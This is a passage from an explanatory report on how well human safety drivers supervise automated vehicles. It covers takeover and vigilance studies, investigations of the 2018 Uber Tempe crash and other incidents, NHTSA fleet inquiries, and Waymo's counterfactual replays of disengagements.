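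Drivers who take over quickly can still steer badly. Goodridge, Gonçalves and colleagues, in *The impact of N-back-induced mental workload and time budget on takeover performance*, published online in November 2025, tested 37 drivers with a hands-off Level 2 system in a simulator. The vehicle ahead slowed down, leaving either three or five seconds before a collision. Drivers with three seconds responded faster but steered more erratically afterwards. A memory task that occupied drivers' minds without taking their eyes off the road had no consistent effect on how quickly or how well they took over. Goodridge and colleagues suggest that people brake for a slowing vehicle almost automatically, and that the task might interfere more with a lane change, which needs more thought. They removed collisions from the data as invalid responses, so their results describe only the takeovers that avoided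 a crash.

### Does better automation make the job harder?

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating a task can make the work left to people harder. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave people the rest, including the unusual situations the machine cannot handle. People get little practice at the task, even though they need more skill than usual when something goes wrong. They also have to watch a machine that almost never fails, which people do badly. Victor and colleagues apply the argument to cars, saying that the better the automation, the less attentive drivers are and the less able they are to resume control.

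The evidence on attention is mixed. In experiments by the AAA Foundation, an American road safety charity, a test of mental workload suggested that drivers worked harder with Level 2 automation than without it, so they may have paid more attention to the road. This may not hold over long-term use, because two of the three groups in the Volvo trial became more distracted after two weeks.

Lee and colleagues found a clearer effect on how quickly people act. They put 48 experienced drivers in a moving-base simulator at the University of Leeds, on city streets with a limit of 30 miles per hour. Each person drove two routes by hand and supervised hands-off Level 2 automation on two others. Hazards or possible hazards appeared about once a minute. When a pedestrian crossed or an oncoming car turned across their path, people looked at the hazard about as early when supervising as when driving. But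 they braked or steered later when supervising, and a car at 30 miles per hour travels more than 13 metres in a second. The delay was 0.97 seconds for a pedestrian from the left, 0.64 for one from the right and 1.05 for the turning car.

People who were driving often slowed or moved over before the situation became dangerous. When the pedestrian came from the left, drivers acted on average 0.58 seconds before the danger developed, while supervisors acted 0.39 seconds after. Lee and colleagues had told the supervisors that the car could not detect hazards, so they had no reason to wait for it to react. But the researchers had also asked them to keep the automation on as much as possible, which may have discouraged early takeovers. A safety driver who wants to avoid interrupting a test has a similar reason to wait.

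This evidence supports Bainbridge's view that supervising automation is harder than it looks, but not yet her stronger claim that it gets harder as automation improves. Testing the stronger claim would require the same drivers to supervise software with different failure rates, for long enough to get used to each. Lee and colleagues used a system that never responded to hazards, George and colleagues used one that failed in every trial, and Victor and colleagues used one that was highly reliable. Differences between their results could come from the roads, the tasks or the people, as well as from the failure rates. The best support for the stronger claim comes from laboratory vigilance tests, in which people detect rare signals less accurately and more slowly than frequent ones.

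Even if the stronger claim is true, better software may still reduce crashes. In the example of the driver who adjusts to rarer errors, the share of errors missed rises from 10% to 35%, but errors are a tenth as common, so crashes from missed errors fall by almost two-thirds. A driver who misses 1 error in 10 at first would have to miss every one to cancel out a tenfold improvement. A more attentive driver's miss rate can rise by a larger factor, so the companies with the best drivers have the most to lose if attention declines.

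### Volunteers and paid safety drivers

These experiments mostly tested volunteers. Lee and colleagues recruited regular drivers who drove about 8,000 miles a year on average, and George and colleagues recruited students and researchers. A safety driver has more training, knows the software's recent faults and has no other task while the car drives itself. Practice should also help, since people in the studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed were one second faster at their second takeover.

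Vigilance research gives another reason for optimism about training. People who practised with frequent signals did better later, even when signals had become rare. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment in which several hundred practice trials made detection almost automatic. Performance on tasks learned to this level did not decline over the session. Drivers may not be able to learn to spot a car's mistakes this automatically, because a dangerous error can take many forms.

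Unlike the volunteers, paid drivers supervise for hours a day, often on familiar streets, and may go weeks without seeing a serious error. The radar crews' attention failed even though they were trained and motivated. Professionals may therefore respond faster than the laboratory times at the start of a shift and slower near the end.

Research on the job itself is scarcer. In *Work with AI and Work for AI*, Chu, Zong and colleagues (2023) interviewed safety drivers about their experience of the job and treated it as labour that serves AI development. Interviews can reveal pressures that a half-hour simulator session cannot reproduce, but they cannot establish how often drivers miss errors. Drivers do not know about mistakes they failed to notice, and as employees they may be reluctant to admit the ones they did notice.

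None of these studies shows what share of silent errors trained safety drivers miss over an ordinary working day, or how that share changes between the first hour and the last, or between a driver's first month and second year. The companies are well placed to measure this. By late 2020, Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads, most with a trained operator in the driving seat, according to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020).

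### Monitoring, second crew members, breaks and planted errors

Cameras and reminders are good at keeping a driver's eyes on the road. Their effect on crashes is less certain, as the drivers who hit an object in plain view show. NatCen, a British research institute, reviewed 59 studies of driver assistance and reports that researchers see monitoring and training as potential solutions, which does not show that they prevent crashes. Chouchane, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Supervisory Gaze Behaviour Under Different Automation Durations in Level 2 Driving*, propose linking how a driver's gaze moves between areas to readiness to take over. That could detect more than whether the driver's eyes are on the road, but a gaze pattern still cannot show whether the driver expects the car to brake.

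Drivers whose eyes had been closed took 1.19 seconds longer to take over than alert drivers with no other task. A drowsiness alarm that opens a driver's eyes before an error occurs could therefore save roughly that much time, or less if the driver is still sleepy. The car or the scene prompted the drivers in this comparison to act, but a sleeping driver may completely miss an error that comes without warning.

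People can also learn to satisfy a check without paying attention. Railways have long used pedals and buttons that a train driver must press regularly to show they are awake. *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026) explains that drivers can come to press them out of habit, even when they have become less alert and less aware of the situation. A sensor that only checks for hands on a steering wheel has the same weakness.

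A second crew member could catch errors that the driver misses, but none of the experiments described here tested a pair. If each person missed 1 error in 10 independently, the pair would miss only 1 in 100. Two people who have watched the same software perform well for weeks are unlikely to miss errors independently, because both may trust it in the same situations. Drivers gain about half a second from a takeover request, which suggests that a co-driver's warning would also help. However, a car gives its request as soon as it detects a problem, while a co-driver must notice the problem and then speak.

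Mackworth found that shorter watches, breaks and feedback all improved performance on his clock test. The usual timing of the vigilance decrement suggests changing drivers every 20 to 30 minutes. Under the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's baseline, drivers take a break after two hours, which would be at least 85 minutes after the decline was complete. But supervising a car in traffic is more varied than watching a dial, so the laboratory timing may not carry over. Each change of driver also creates another handover. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) mentions a fatigue management programme for the company's vehicle operators but gives no measurement of its effect on missed errors.

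Planting test errors would expose drivers to errors more often. Laboratory studies support doing this, since people detect signals more accurately and quickly when the signals are more frequent. But drivers might learn to recognise the planted errors rather than real ones, and they might take over more often when they don't need to. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, repetition did not reliably make people quicker and had no significant effect on most measures.

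A planted error is also dangerous if the driver misses it. The consortium's rule against deliberately causing faults on public roads largely limits planted errors to simulators and closed courses, where drivers expect something to go wrong. A company could hide harmless signals in ordinary shifts, such as a symbol on the display that the driver must report. This would test whether the driver was watching the display, but not whether they would brake when the car failed to.

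## Crashes with a person on board: what investigators found

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. A safety driver was in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) and concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

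In other crashes, the people on board were alert and acted, but they lacked the right control or their own action led to the collision. Investigators can describe these failures in detail, but they seldom hear about the times when a driver braked early enough to avoid a crash, so their reports cannot show how often people succeed.

### Tempe: the last six seconds

The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route and had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. Shortly before 10 p.m. it rounded a long curve in the right-hand lane at about 45 miles per hour. Herzberg was crossing from the central reservation on the car's left, more than 100 metres from the nearest pedestrian crossing. The ADS detected her from about 107 metres away.

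| Seconds before impact | Speed | How the ADS classified Herzberg | What the driver and car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 44 mph | Not yet detected | The driver looked down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | 44 mph | A vehicle, not in the car's path | The car carried on |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | An unknown object, standing still | The car carried on |
| 4.2 | 45 mph | A vehicle, standing still | The car carried on |
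| 3.9 | 45 mph | A vehicle, travelling along the next lane | The car left the curve, 74 metres from the point of impact |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object | The car carried on |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | 45 mph | A bicycle, first standing still, then travelling along the next lane | The car carried on |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | The ADS planned to steer around her |
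| 1.2 | 43 mph | A bicycle, in the car's path | Steering around her was no longer possible, and the ADS held back its braking |
| About 1 | 43 mph | A bicycle, in the car's path | The driver looked up |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | A bicycle, in the car's path | An alert sounded and the ADS planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | A bicycle, in the car's path | The driver turned the wheel, which switched off the ADS |

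The driver first braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The ADS tracked Herzberg for 4.4 seconds before it detected that she was in danger. It predicted an object's path partly from its past positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the object's classification changed. It then predicted by default that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow that lane and that an unknown object would stay where it was. Neither default matched a person walking across the road. The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to predict that pedestrians might cross the road away from a crossing, although Uber's safety drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered people doing so.

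Uber's engineers had also limited how the car could brake in an emergency, because they worried that false alarms would make it brake violently. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or building up the braking faster than a set limit, the ADS waited one second before responding while it checked the hazard again. The driver could take over during that second but received no alert. If the danger remained, the ADS braked hard only when this would avoid the collision completely. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, even though hard braking would have made the impact less severe.

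Removing the one-second delay alone would have slowed the car only slightly before it hit Herzberg. The car was about 22 metres away when the delay began, and the ADS's limits made its braking build up slowly. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the ADS had started braking at once within those limits, the car would have hit her at about 35 miles per hour instead of 39. Uber later let the braking build up four times as fast, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 miles per hour. Preventing the crash required the software to recognise the danger earlier, or the driver to see it.

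### What the driver was doing

Uber told its safety drivers to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and it banned phones. A camera in the car recorded this driver looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her personal phone, for 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads. One of these glances, on the same stretch of road during the first lap, lasted 26.5 seconds, long enough for a car at 45 miles per hour to travel more than 500 metres.

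Her streaming account played a television programme throughout the trip. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's log showed no input from her then. The NTSB attributed her long distraction to automation complacency, the tendency to watch a system less carefully when it rarely fails. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times.

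She was already looking at the console before the car left Uber's premises, so the vigilance decrement does not explain her behaviour well. The NTSB also found no evidence of fatigue.

Just over 19 minutes before the crash, the automated driving system alerted the safety driver that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. In the crash itself, the alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

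Police and investigators returned to the site at night to find out what an attentive driver could have seen. The streetlights lit Herzberg's path, and nothing blocked the view. A driver might still have missed her 5.6 seconds before impact, because people in a curve tend to look along their own lane. But when the car reached the straight, 3.9 seconds before impact, she was where an attentive driver would normally look. The NTSB calculated that the car would have stopped in time if the driver had braked fully within 1.9 seconds of that point. It estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice her and start to respond.

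The 1.9-second figure looks conservative. At the braking rate police measured on that road, the car needed about 22 metres to stop from 45 miles per hour. That left 52 of the 74 metres, or about 2.6 seconds, for the driver to react. Takeover times for Level 2 systems averaged 2.14 seconds in the review by Zhang and colleagues, so a typical attentive driver would have stopped before reaching Herzberg. A driver who took 3 seconds might have hit her at about 27 miles per hour.

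### The protections Uber had removed

The Volvo came from the factory with a system that could detect pedestrians, warn of a collision and brake automatically. It switched off whenever Uber's ADS was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the systems incompatible because the systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake unit could not choose between conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system switched on, using 20 versions of Herzberg's walk and assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. This is a manufacturer's estimate of its own product, but Thatcham Research, a British car-testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a track with a dummy, and the standard Volvo either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

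Uber had also removed the second person from its cars. Until autumn 2017, one employee watched the road from the driver's seat while another sat alongside and noted anything unusual on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made note-taking simpler and gave both jobs to the driver, which let it run more cars. Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, used two people at the time of the crash, according to Fortune (2019).

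The NTSB concluded that this change removed a safeguard and gave the remaining driver more to do. A second person with a laptop might also have missed Herzberg, since the job involved looking at a screen. But that person would almost certainly have noticed the driver watching a phone for a third of the journey, and the driver might not have watched it with someone beside her.

Without a second person, Uber had to rely on the camera inside the car to check whether drivers were paying attention. Managers could watch the recordings but seldom did, and usually only after someone reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they found that 18 drivers had broken the phone rule. They retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. Uber had given the driver in the Tempe crash an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017, but investigators found no sign that anyone had checked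 recordings of her.

### Who was responsible

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, all resulting from an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of testing.

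Only the driver faced criminal charges. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber as a company. A grand jury indicted the driver for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

That outcome fits the probable cause but doesn't reflect most of what the investigators found. Uber knew that its software would make mistakes, but it ran its tests so that one person's distraction was enough for a mistake to become fatal. Herzberg might have survived, even with the same driver, if Uber had kept Volvo's braking system on or regularly reviewed its recordings.

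Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed nine months later on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 miles per hour. It put two people in each car and limited each driver to four hours behind the wheel per shift, with a break after two. A new camera system sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber kept Volvo's system on, removed the one-second delay and allowed its own ADS to brake hard to reduce the severity of a crash. It also changed the software to store an object's previous positions and to account for people crossing anywhere.

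In Uber's simulation of the crash, the newer software began braking more than four seconds before the time of the original impact. This is weak evidence about other crashes, because Uber's engineers had changed the software after studying this one. In December 2020, Uber agreed to sell its self-driving unit to Aurora, another developer.

### Las Vegas: eleven seconds with the wrong control

An attentive person with enough time may still be unable to prevent a collision. On 8 November 2017, an automated shuttle made by the French company Navya was carrying seven passengers and an attendant in downtown Las Vegas, on its first day of public service. A lorry ahead was reversing into an alley. The NTSB's *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle* describes the collision that followed.

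The shuttle detected the lorry at 45 metres and began to slow at 30. When the shuttle was 3.1 metres from the lorry and moving at less than 1 mile per hour, the attendant pressed an emergency stop button as a precaution. The lorry kept moving towards the shuttle. The attendant and passengers waved, and the attendant struck the window with his palm to get the driver's attention. Eleven seconds after the shuttle stopped, the lorry's front tyre hit it, causing minor damage but no injuries.

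The shuttle had no steering wheel or pedals. The attendant needed a hand-held controller to move it or sound its horn, and the controller was in a closed storage space at one end of the cabin. He told investigators that he had considered switching to manual mode but had very little time, and that manual mode was not meant for emergencies. Keolis, the operator, confirmed that this was its policy.

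Eleven seconds is several times longer than an average takeover. With the controller in hand, the attendant would probably have had time to sound a horn, and perhaps to reverse. Pressing the stop button did almost nothing, because the shuttle had nearly stopped by itself and the danger came from the moving lorry.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the lorry driver's reversing and his assumption that the shuttle would stop far enough away. It also found that the collision happened partly because the attendant was not in a position to take manual control. Keolis had told NHTSA that trained drivers would be where they could take control if needed. After the collision, it told attendants to take the controller out at the start of each trip and keep it available.

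### When the person's own action led to the crash

A safety driver can cause a collision by taking over. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber recorded 37 crashes and other incidents involving test cars in automated mode, and in most of them another vehicle hit the Uber. In one, an oncoming vehicle entered the test car's lane, and the safety driver took over, steered away and hit a parked car. The NTSB does not estimate what would have happened without the takeover, but a head-on collision could have been much worse.

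A Waymo driver's intervention in October 2018 looks more clearly harmful. A Waymo test car was driving itself in Mountain View, California, when a car in the lane to its left began to move into its lane. The safety driver saw the car, took over and moved right, but missed a motorcycle that had been behind the Waymo and was now overtaking it. The Waymo moved into the motorcycle's path, and the motorcyclist was injured.

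Waymo said its simulation indicated that the ADS would have avoided a collision by slowing and shifting slightly within its lane. Outsiders could not check this claim, which Waymo was making about its own product. But the driver's mistake is plausible. The ADS had been tracking traffic on every side, while the driver had to decide within moments and could look in only one direction at a time. Braking in the same lane would have required much less knowledge of the surrounding traffic than changing lanes.

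Restarting automation can be as dangerous as interrupting it. On 6 April 2022, a lorry belonging to TuSimple, a self-driving truck company, was travelling on Interstate 10 near Tucson, Arizona, with a safety driver and an engineer on board. When they re-engaged the automated driving system, the lorry swerved left across the freeway and hit a concrete barrier. Nobody was hurt. The Wall Street Journal reported in August that, according to an internal company document, the swerve was caused by a steering command about two and a half minutes old, which the system should have erased.

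TuSimple blamed human error, because the two people had tried to re-engage the system before it was ready. That may explain what triggered the swerve, but a well-designed system would refuse to engage until it was ready and would not carry out an old command at freeway speed. The safety driver had a steering wheel and pedals but very little time to use them. A vehicle accelerating sideways at 3 metres per second squared, for example, crosses a 3.7-metre lane in about 1.6 seconds.

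On 26 August 2021, a Toyota e-Palette, an automated electric bus, hit a visually impaired judo competitor on a pedestrian crossing in the Paralympic athletes' village in Tokyo. He was bruised and had to withdraw from his event. Akio Toyoda, then Toyota's president, said that the bus had stopped at a junction and that the operator on board was moving it off manually, with a joystick, when it hit the athlete at 1 or 2 kilometres per hour.

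Toyota said the bus's sensors then detected him and the bus braked automatically. The operator also pressed the emergency brake, according to the company, but the bus touched him before it stopped. By Toyota's account, the first stop had protected the athlete, and the operator put him in danger by moving off. The operator may have expected him to notice the bus and wait, but he was visually impaired and could not be relied on to do so. Toyota resumed the service a few days later with more staff at junctions and on the buses.

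The five main cases differ in what the person could see, which controls they had and how much time they had to use them.

| Case | What the person could see | Controls | Time available | Effect of acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | Herzberg, if the driver had looked up | Wheel and pedals | 2 to 4 seconds | Too late to help |
| Navya shuttle, Las Vegas, 2017 | The lorry reversing towards the shuttle | Stop buttons; controller and horn in storage | 11 seconds after the shuttle stopped | Almost none |
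| TuSimple lorry, Tucson, 2022 | The road, but probably not the old steering command | Wheel and pedals | Probably under 2 seconds after the swerve began | Re-engaging the ADS triggered the swerve |
| Toyota e-Palette, Tokyo, 2021 | The crossing and the people near it | Joystick and emergency brake | Unlimited before moving off; very little afterwards | Moving off harmed; braking came too late |
| Waymo, Mountain View, 2018 | The merging car; the driver missed the motorcycle | Wheel and pedals | Moments | Harmed, according to Waymo's simulation |

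Closer attention from the person on board would have helped most in Tempe and might have helped in Mountain View and Tokyo. A camera watching the driver's eyes would have properly addressed only the Tempe crash. In Las Vegas, the attendant needed a different control. In Tucson, the most useful safeguard would have been a software check that prevented the system from starting.

### Fleets under investigation, 2024 to 2026

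NHTSA's defect investigators look for patterns across a fleet, unlike the single-crash investigations described so far. In May 2024 they opened an inquiry into Zoox after two of its Toyota Highlander test cars, each with a safety driver on board, braked suddenly and motorcyclists hit them from behind. Zoox recalled the software in 258 vehicles, and NHTSA closed the inquiry in 2025. A safety driver can do little about this type of error, because the vehicle behind may already be too close by the time the driver realises the car is braking for no reason.

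A larger case began on 6 May 2026, when NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride, which supplies robotaxis to Uber in Dallas. The opening document, *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026), estimates that about 200 vehicles used Avride's system. NHTSA acted on crash reports that companies must file when an ADS is involved. *Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes* (Jones, 2026) reports that the agency identified 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, which caused property damage and one minor injury.

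In every Avride crash that NHTSA investigators reviewed, the automated driving system was driving while an operator supervised from the driver's seat, according to an agency statement in Off the Kuff's *Another robotaxi company with accident problems*. Video of the crashes showed Avride's cars changing lanes into other vehicles, failing to slow for stopped or slow traffic, failing to avoid vehicles entering their lane, and hitting stationary objects partly blocking the way. In the crash that caused the injury, the car clipped the open door of a parked pickup truck.

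Some of these errors would leave even an alert operator very little time. Two cars side by side in neighbouring lanes may be 1.5 metres apart. If one moves sideways at 0.8 metres per second, roughly the pace of an ordinary lane change, they touch in less than two seconds. An operator has more time to react to a stationary object such as a skip, because it is usually visible from a distance.

Jones found that only one of the crash reports mentions an operator trying to intervene. This suggests that operators often reacted late or not at all, but does not prove it, because companies write these reports themselves and may leave out braking that made no difference.

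According to *Avride Autonomous Vehicle Crashes Investigated by Feds*, Avride replied that a trained safety operator had supervised the vehicle in every incident, that most of the vehicles were moving slowly, and that other road users had set off many of the events. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* reports that Avride also said its incidents had become steadily less frequent relative to the distance driven. If other drivers caused some of the crashes, an operator may have been unable to prevent them. But having a trained operator on board is a reason to expect fewer crashes, so it does not by itself excuse those that happened.

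Avride recalled its software on 19 August 2026, according to NHTSA's acknowledgement, *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Vehicle Movement* (2026). In its filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059*, the company explained that the automated driving system (ADS) could in some situations make inaccurate sideways movements "with high confidence". The system gives the operator no warning of these errors. According to the filing, NHTSA cited 21 incidents, rather than the 16 given in press reports. The Machine Record reports that the recall covered 223 vehicles and that Avride was due to update all of them by 31 August.

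Neither count is enough to judge how good Avride's operators were. If 16 of 20 potential crashes happened despite the operators, the supervision hardly worked, but if it was 16 of 2,000, they prevented more than 99%. NHTSA would receive the same 16 reports in both cases, because companies have to report crashes but not the ones that operators prevent.

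## Estimating the crashes that safety drivers prevented

A prevented crash leaves no crash report, so any estimate has to start from the takeovers. The company may have recordings of them, but these don't show what the ADS would have done if the driver hadn't taken over. Most takeovers happen when no crash is coming, so counting every one as a prevented crash would make the estimate far too high.

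Counterfactual simulation is a computer replay that estimates what would have happened if the safety driver had not intervened. Google, whose self-driving project became Waymo, used it on its Californian test cars between September 2014 and November 2015, when its drivers took over 69 times for safety reasons. Fortune (2016) reported that the simulator predicted the car would otherwise have touched another object 13 times, and that Google's software would have been at fault in 10 of those cases. Waymo later published a much larger set of results from its driving around Phoenix, Arizona.

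### How the replay works

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, by Schwall and colleagues, explains the method with an example. A test car slows for a pedestrian standing near a crossing, with another car behind it. The safety driver sees that the pedestrian is not going to cross, takes over and speeds up again.

Waymo's engineers start with the log at the moment of takeover. They give the driving software the car's position, direction, speed and acceleration, along with the sensor recordings, and let it continue driving in simulation for a few seconds. In this example, the simulated car keeps slowing for the pedestrian.

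The engineers then compare the simulated car's path with the recorded paths of everyone else. In reality, the Waymo sped up again, so the car behind did not slow down. The replay therefore shows that car driving into the back of the Waymo, although a real driver would probably have braked.

Where paths overlap like this, Waymo replaces the other person's recorded movements with a model of how people avoid collisions. When the car ahead does something unexpected, the modelled driver brakes or swerves after a delay, within human limits. Waymo calibrated these models on real collisions and near-collisions, with different versions for lorries, cyclists and pedestrians. If the vehicles still touch, the engineers count a simulated contact and estimate its severity from the object, the speed and the angle of impact.

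### Waymo's 47 contacts

The dataset covers 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove themselves in 2019 with a safety driver on board, and 65,000 driverless miles from January 2019 to September 2020. All the driving was on roads with speed limits of up to 45 miles per hour, and the driverless cars did not run in heavy rain or dust storms.

Schwall and colleagues counted every touch, including a pedestrian walking into the side of a stationary car. There were 20 real contacts, and the replays predicted 27 more if safety drivers had not taken over. In two of the real contacts, the driver had taken over beforehand, and the replay predicted a harder impact without the takeover. Waymo counted those two as simulated, at their simulated severity, so its published totals are 18 real contacts and 29 simulated.

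| Type of contact | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Angled, such as at a junction | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe, same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Reversing | 1 | 1 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist touching a stationary Waymo | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

Thirty of the 47 contacts were so light that they were unlikely to injure anyone. The other 17 had at least a 10% chance of causing a minor injury or worse, and eight of those were severe enough to set off an airbag in one of the vehicles. None reached the next class of severity, but 6.1 million miles is too few to measure the rate of serious crashes. Even with none in that distance, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one every 2 million miles.

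In nearly all the contacts, someone else made a mistake or broke a traffic rule. In the worst one, which was simulated, a car turned left across the Waymo's path at a junction with traffic lights. The simulated ADS braked, slowing the Waymo by 12 miles per hour before an impact that came close to the threshold for more serious injuries. In four others, a car tried to pass the Waymo on the right while the Waymo was slowing to turn right with its indicator on. The safety driver took over each time, but in the simulations the ADS made the turn and the cars collided.

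### What the counts imply

With a safety driver on board, Waymo's cars had 19 real contacts, or one every 321,000 miles. Adding the 27 contacts that simulations predicted without the driver's intervention would bring the total to 46, or one every 133,000 miles. On these figures, the drivers prevented 59% of contacts. Because there were so few events, the uncertainty from chance alone ranges from about 44% to 72%.

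The other 41% include crashes that a safety driver could have done little to prevent. Most of the real contacts were rear-end collisions, and in eight of them another vehicle hit a Waymo that had already stopped.

Excluding the driverless contact, the safety drivers prevented or softened only 2 of 15 rear-end contacts (13%) but 27 of 31 contacts of other types (87%). They also prevented or softened 13 of the 16 contacts that carried a meaningful risk of injury. Because they prevented or softened so few rear-end contacts, the overall figure of 59% depends heavily on how often other people drove into the back of a Waymo. It might be lower on busier roads, even if the safety drivers were just as good.

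The 27 prevented contacts can include cases where the software made no error, such as a lorry ignoring a stop sign and heading for a self-driving car that is being driven correctly. Schwall and colleagues also caution against treating their safety drivers as typical of ordinary motorists. Waymo chose people with good records, trained them in defensive driving and gave them no task other than watching.

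Google's 13 predicted contacts came in about 424,000 miles, or one every 33,000 miles. Waymo's 27 came about one-seventh as often, at one every 226,000 miles. Better software probably explains part of the change, but the company had also moved from California to the suburbs of Phoenix, and its methods may have changed.

### How far to trust the replays

The result of a replay often depends on how the other person is assumed to react. In one of Waymo's simulations, a car was driving the wrong way at night. The simulated Waymo braked to a stop in its lane, and the other car hit it at 29 miles per hour. Waymo assumed that the other driver was badly impaired or tired and would not have swerved. That is plausible, but the cars might not have collided under a different assumption.

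Waymo's models also give only one reaction to each situation, whereas real drivers' reactions vary. Suppose safety drivers take over in 100 situations, each of which would have led to a collision only if another driver was distracted, and the chance of that was 5%. The takeovers would prevent five collisions on average, but a model in which the other driver always reacts normally would count none. Schwall and colleagues suggest that future work could give each replay a probability of contact instead of recording only whether contact occurred.

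The method can miss prevented crashes in other ways. Waymo modelled new reactions by other road users only where the first replay showed an overlap. If a cyclist stopped because the safety driver braked, the recorded cyclist also stops in the replay, so the replay may not show a collision that would have happened without the braking. A driver may also prevent a crash at roadworks by taking over well before them, but the replays last only seconds and end before the simulated car gets there.

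Needless takeovers are hard to count. In Waymo's data, more than 99.9% of disengagements would have led to no contact, but most of these had nothing to do with safety. Google's 69 safety takeovers are a better guide. Its simulator predicted no contact in 56 of them, but not all 56 were needless. In each case, Google found something in the car's behaviour that could cause a contact in other circumstances, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Google Reports Self-Driving Car Mistakes*.

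Some takeovers cause crashes, as one by a Waymo safety driver did in Mountain View in 2018. A fair estimate would subtract these crashes from the number prevented, but the Phoenix figures don't. If a driver had swerved into another car that the ADS would have avoided, the crash would have been counted among the real contacts.

Waymo replayed each takeover with the software version the car was running at the time. A newer version might have done better, but partly because engineers had used those same takeovers to improve it. The results therefore apply to Waymo's 2019 software and cannot be used to estimate how many crashes a safety driver would prevent in one of its cars in 2026.

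Waymo also stood to benefit from a low count of simulated contacts, which would make its software look ready to drive alone. The company built the simulator, owned the models of human behaviour and held the recordings. It published a description of every type of contact and diagrams of the most severe ones, so outsiders could question individual cases, but they could not rerun the replays. Consumer Watchdog, an American campaign group, had asked Google to release its videos and technical data for the same reason.

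Researchers can test such a simulator by running it on close encounters in which the safety driver did not take over and comparing its predictions with what happened. They can also check its predictions against driverless operation. At the rate implied by the replays, Waymo's 65,000 driverless miles should have produced about 0.5 contacts. There was one, when another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind. That is consistent with the prediction, but also with a true rate several times higher or lower. Waymo's driverless fleet now covers many times that distance every week, so the company could run a far stronger test if it compared the same software on the same roads.

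### California's disengagement reports

For more than a decade, the main public record of takeovers came from California, which required companies to report their test cars' disengagements every year. A disengagement is the end of automated driving, either because the person took over or because the system handed back control. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the state counted only disengagements in which the technology detected a failure or safety required the driver to take control immediately.

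Companies had to judge for themselves when safety required a disengagement, and the definition they used greatly affects the total. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* notes that Waymo reported 110 disengagements in 1.45 million miles in California in 2019, or one every 13,182 miles. Waymo's Phoenix dataset for the same year counts every end of automated driving, whatever the reason. If fewer than 0.1% of these led to a simulated contact, the 27 such contacts imply at least 27,000 disengagements, or one every 226 miles or less. Californian roads cannot plausibly account for the difference between the two rates, which is a factor of almost 60.

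Researchers nevertheless used the Californian reports heavily, because little else was public. Sinha, Chand and colleagues (2021) released a cleaned version of the data for 2014 to 2019, to spare others the slow work of preparing it, in *Crash and disengagement data of autonomous vehicles on public roads in California*.

Several analyses compared disengagements with crashes. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes one that found an average of one accident per 178 disengagements. *Mixed-Effects Model to Assess the Effect of Disengagements on Speed* reports that Boggs and colleagues examined 159,840 disengagements and 124 crashes, which works out to one crash per 1,289 disengagements. Neither ratio is the chance that a takeover ends in a crash, because many of the crashes happened without a takeover, such as when someone drove into a stationary test car, and because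 the number of disengagements depended on what each company chose to report.

In *Autonomous Vehicles*, Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016) studied the first reports, which covered about 460,000 miles, 92% of them driven by Google. At Google and Mercedes-Benz, months with more automatic disengagements per mile also had more manual ones (correlation 0.73). Dixit and colleagues concluded that drivers who see the system fail trust it less and take over more readily. But poor software or difficult streets would increase both rates even if drivers' trust never changed.

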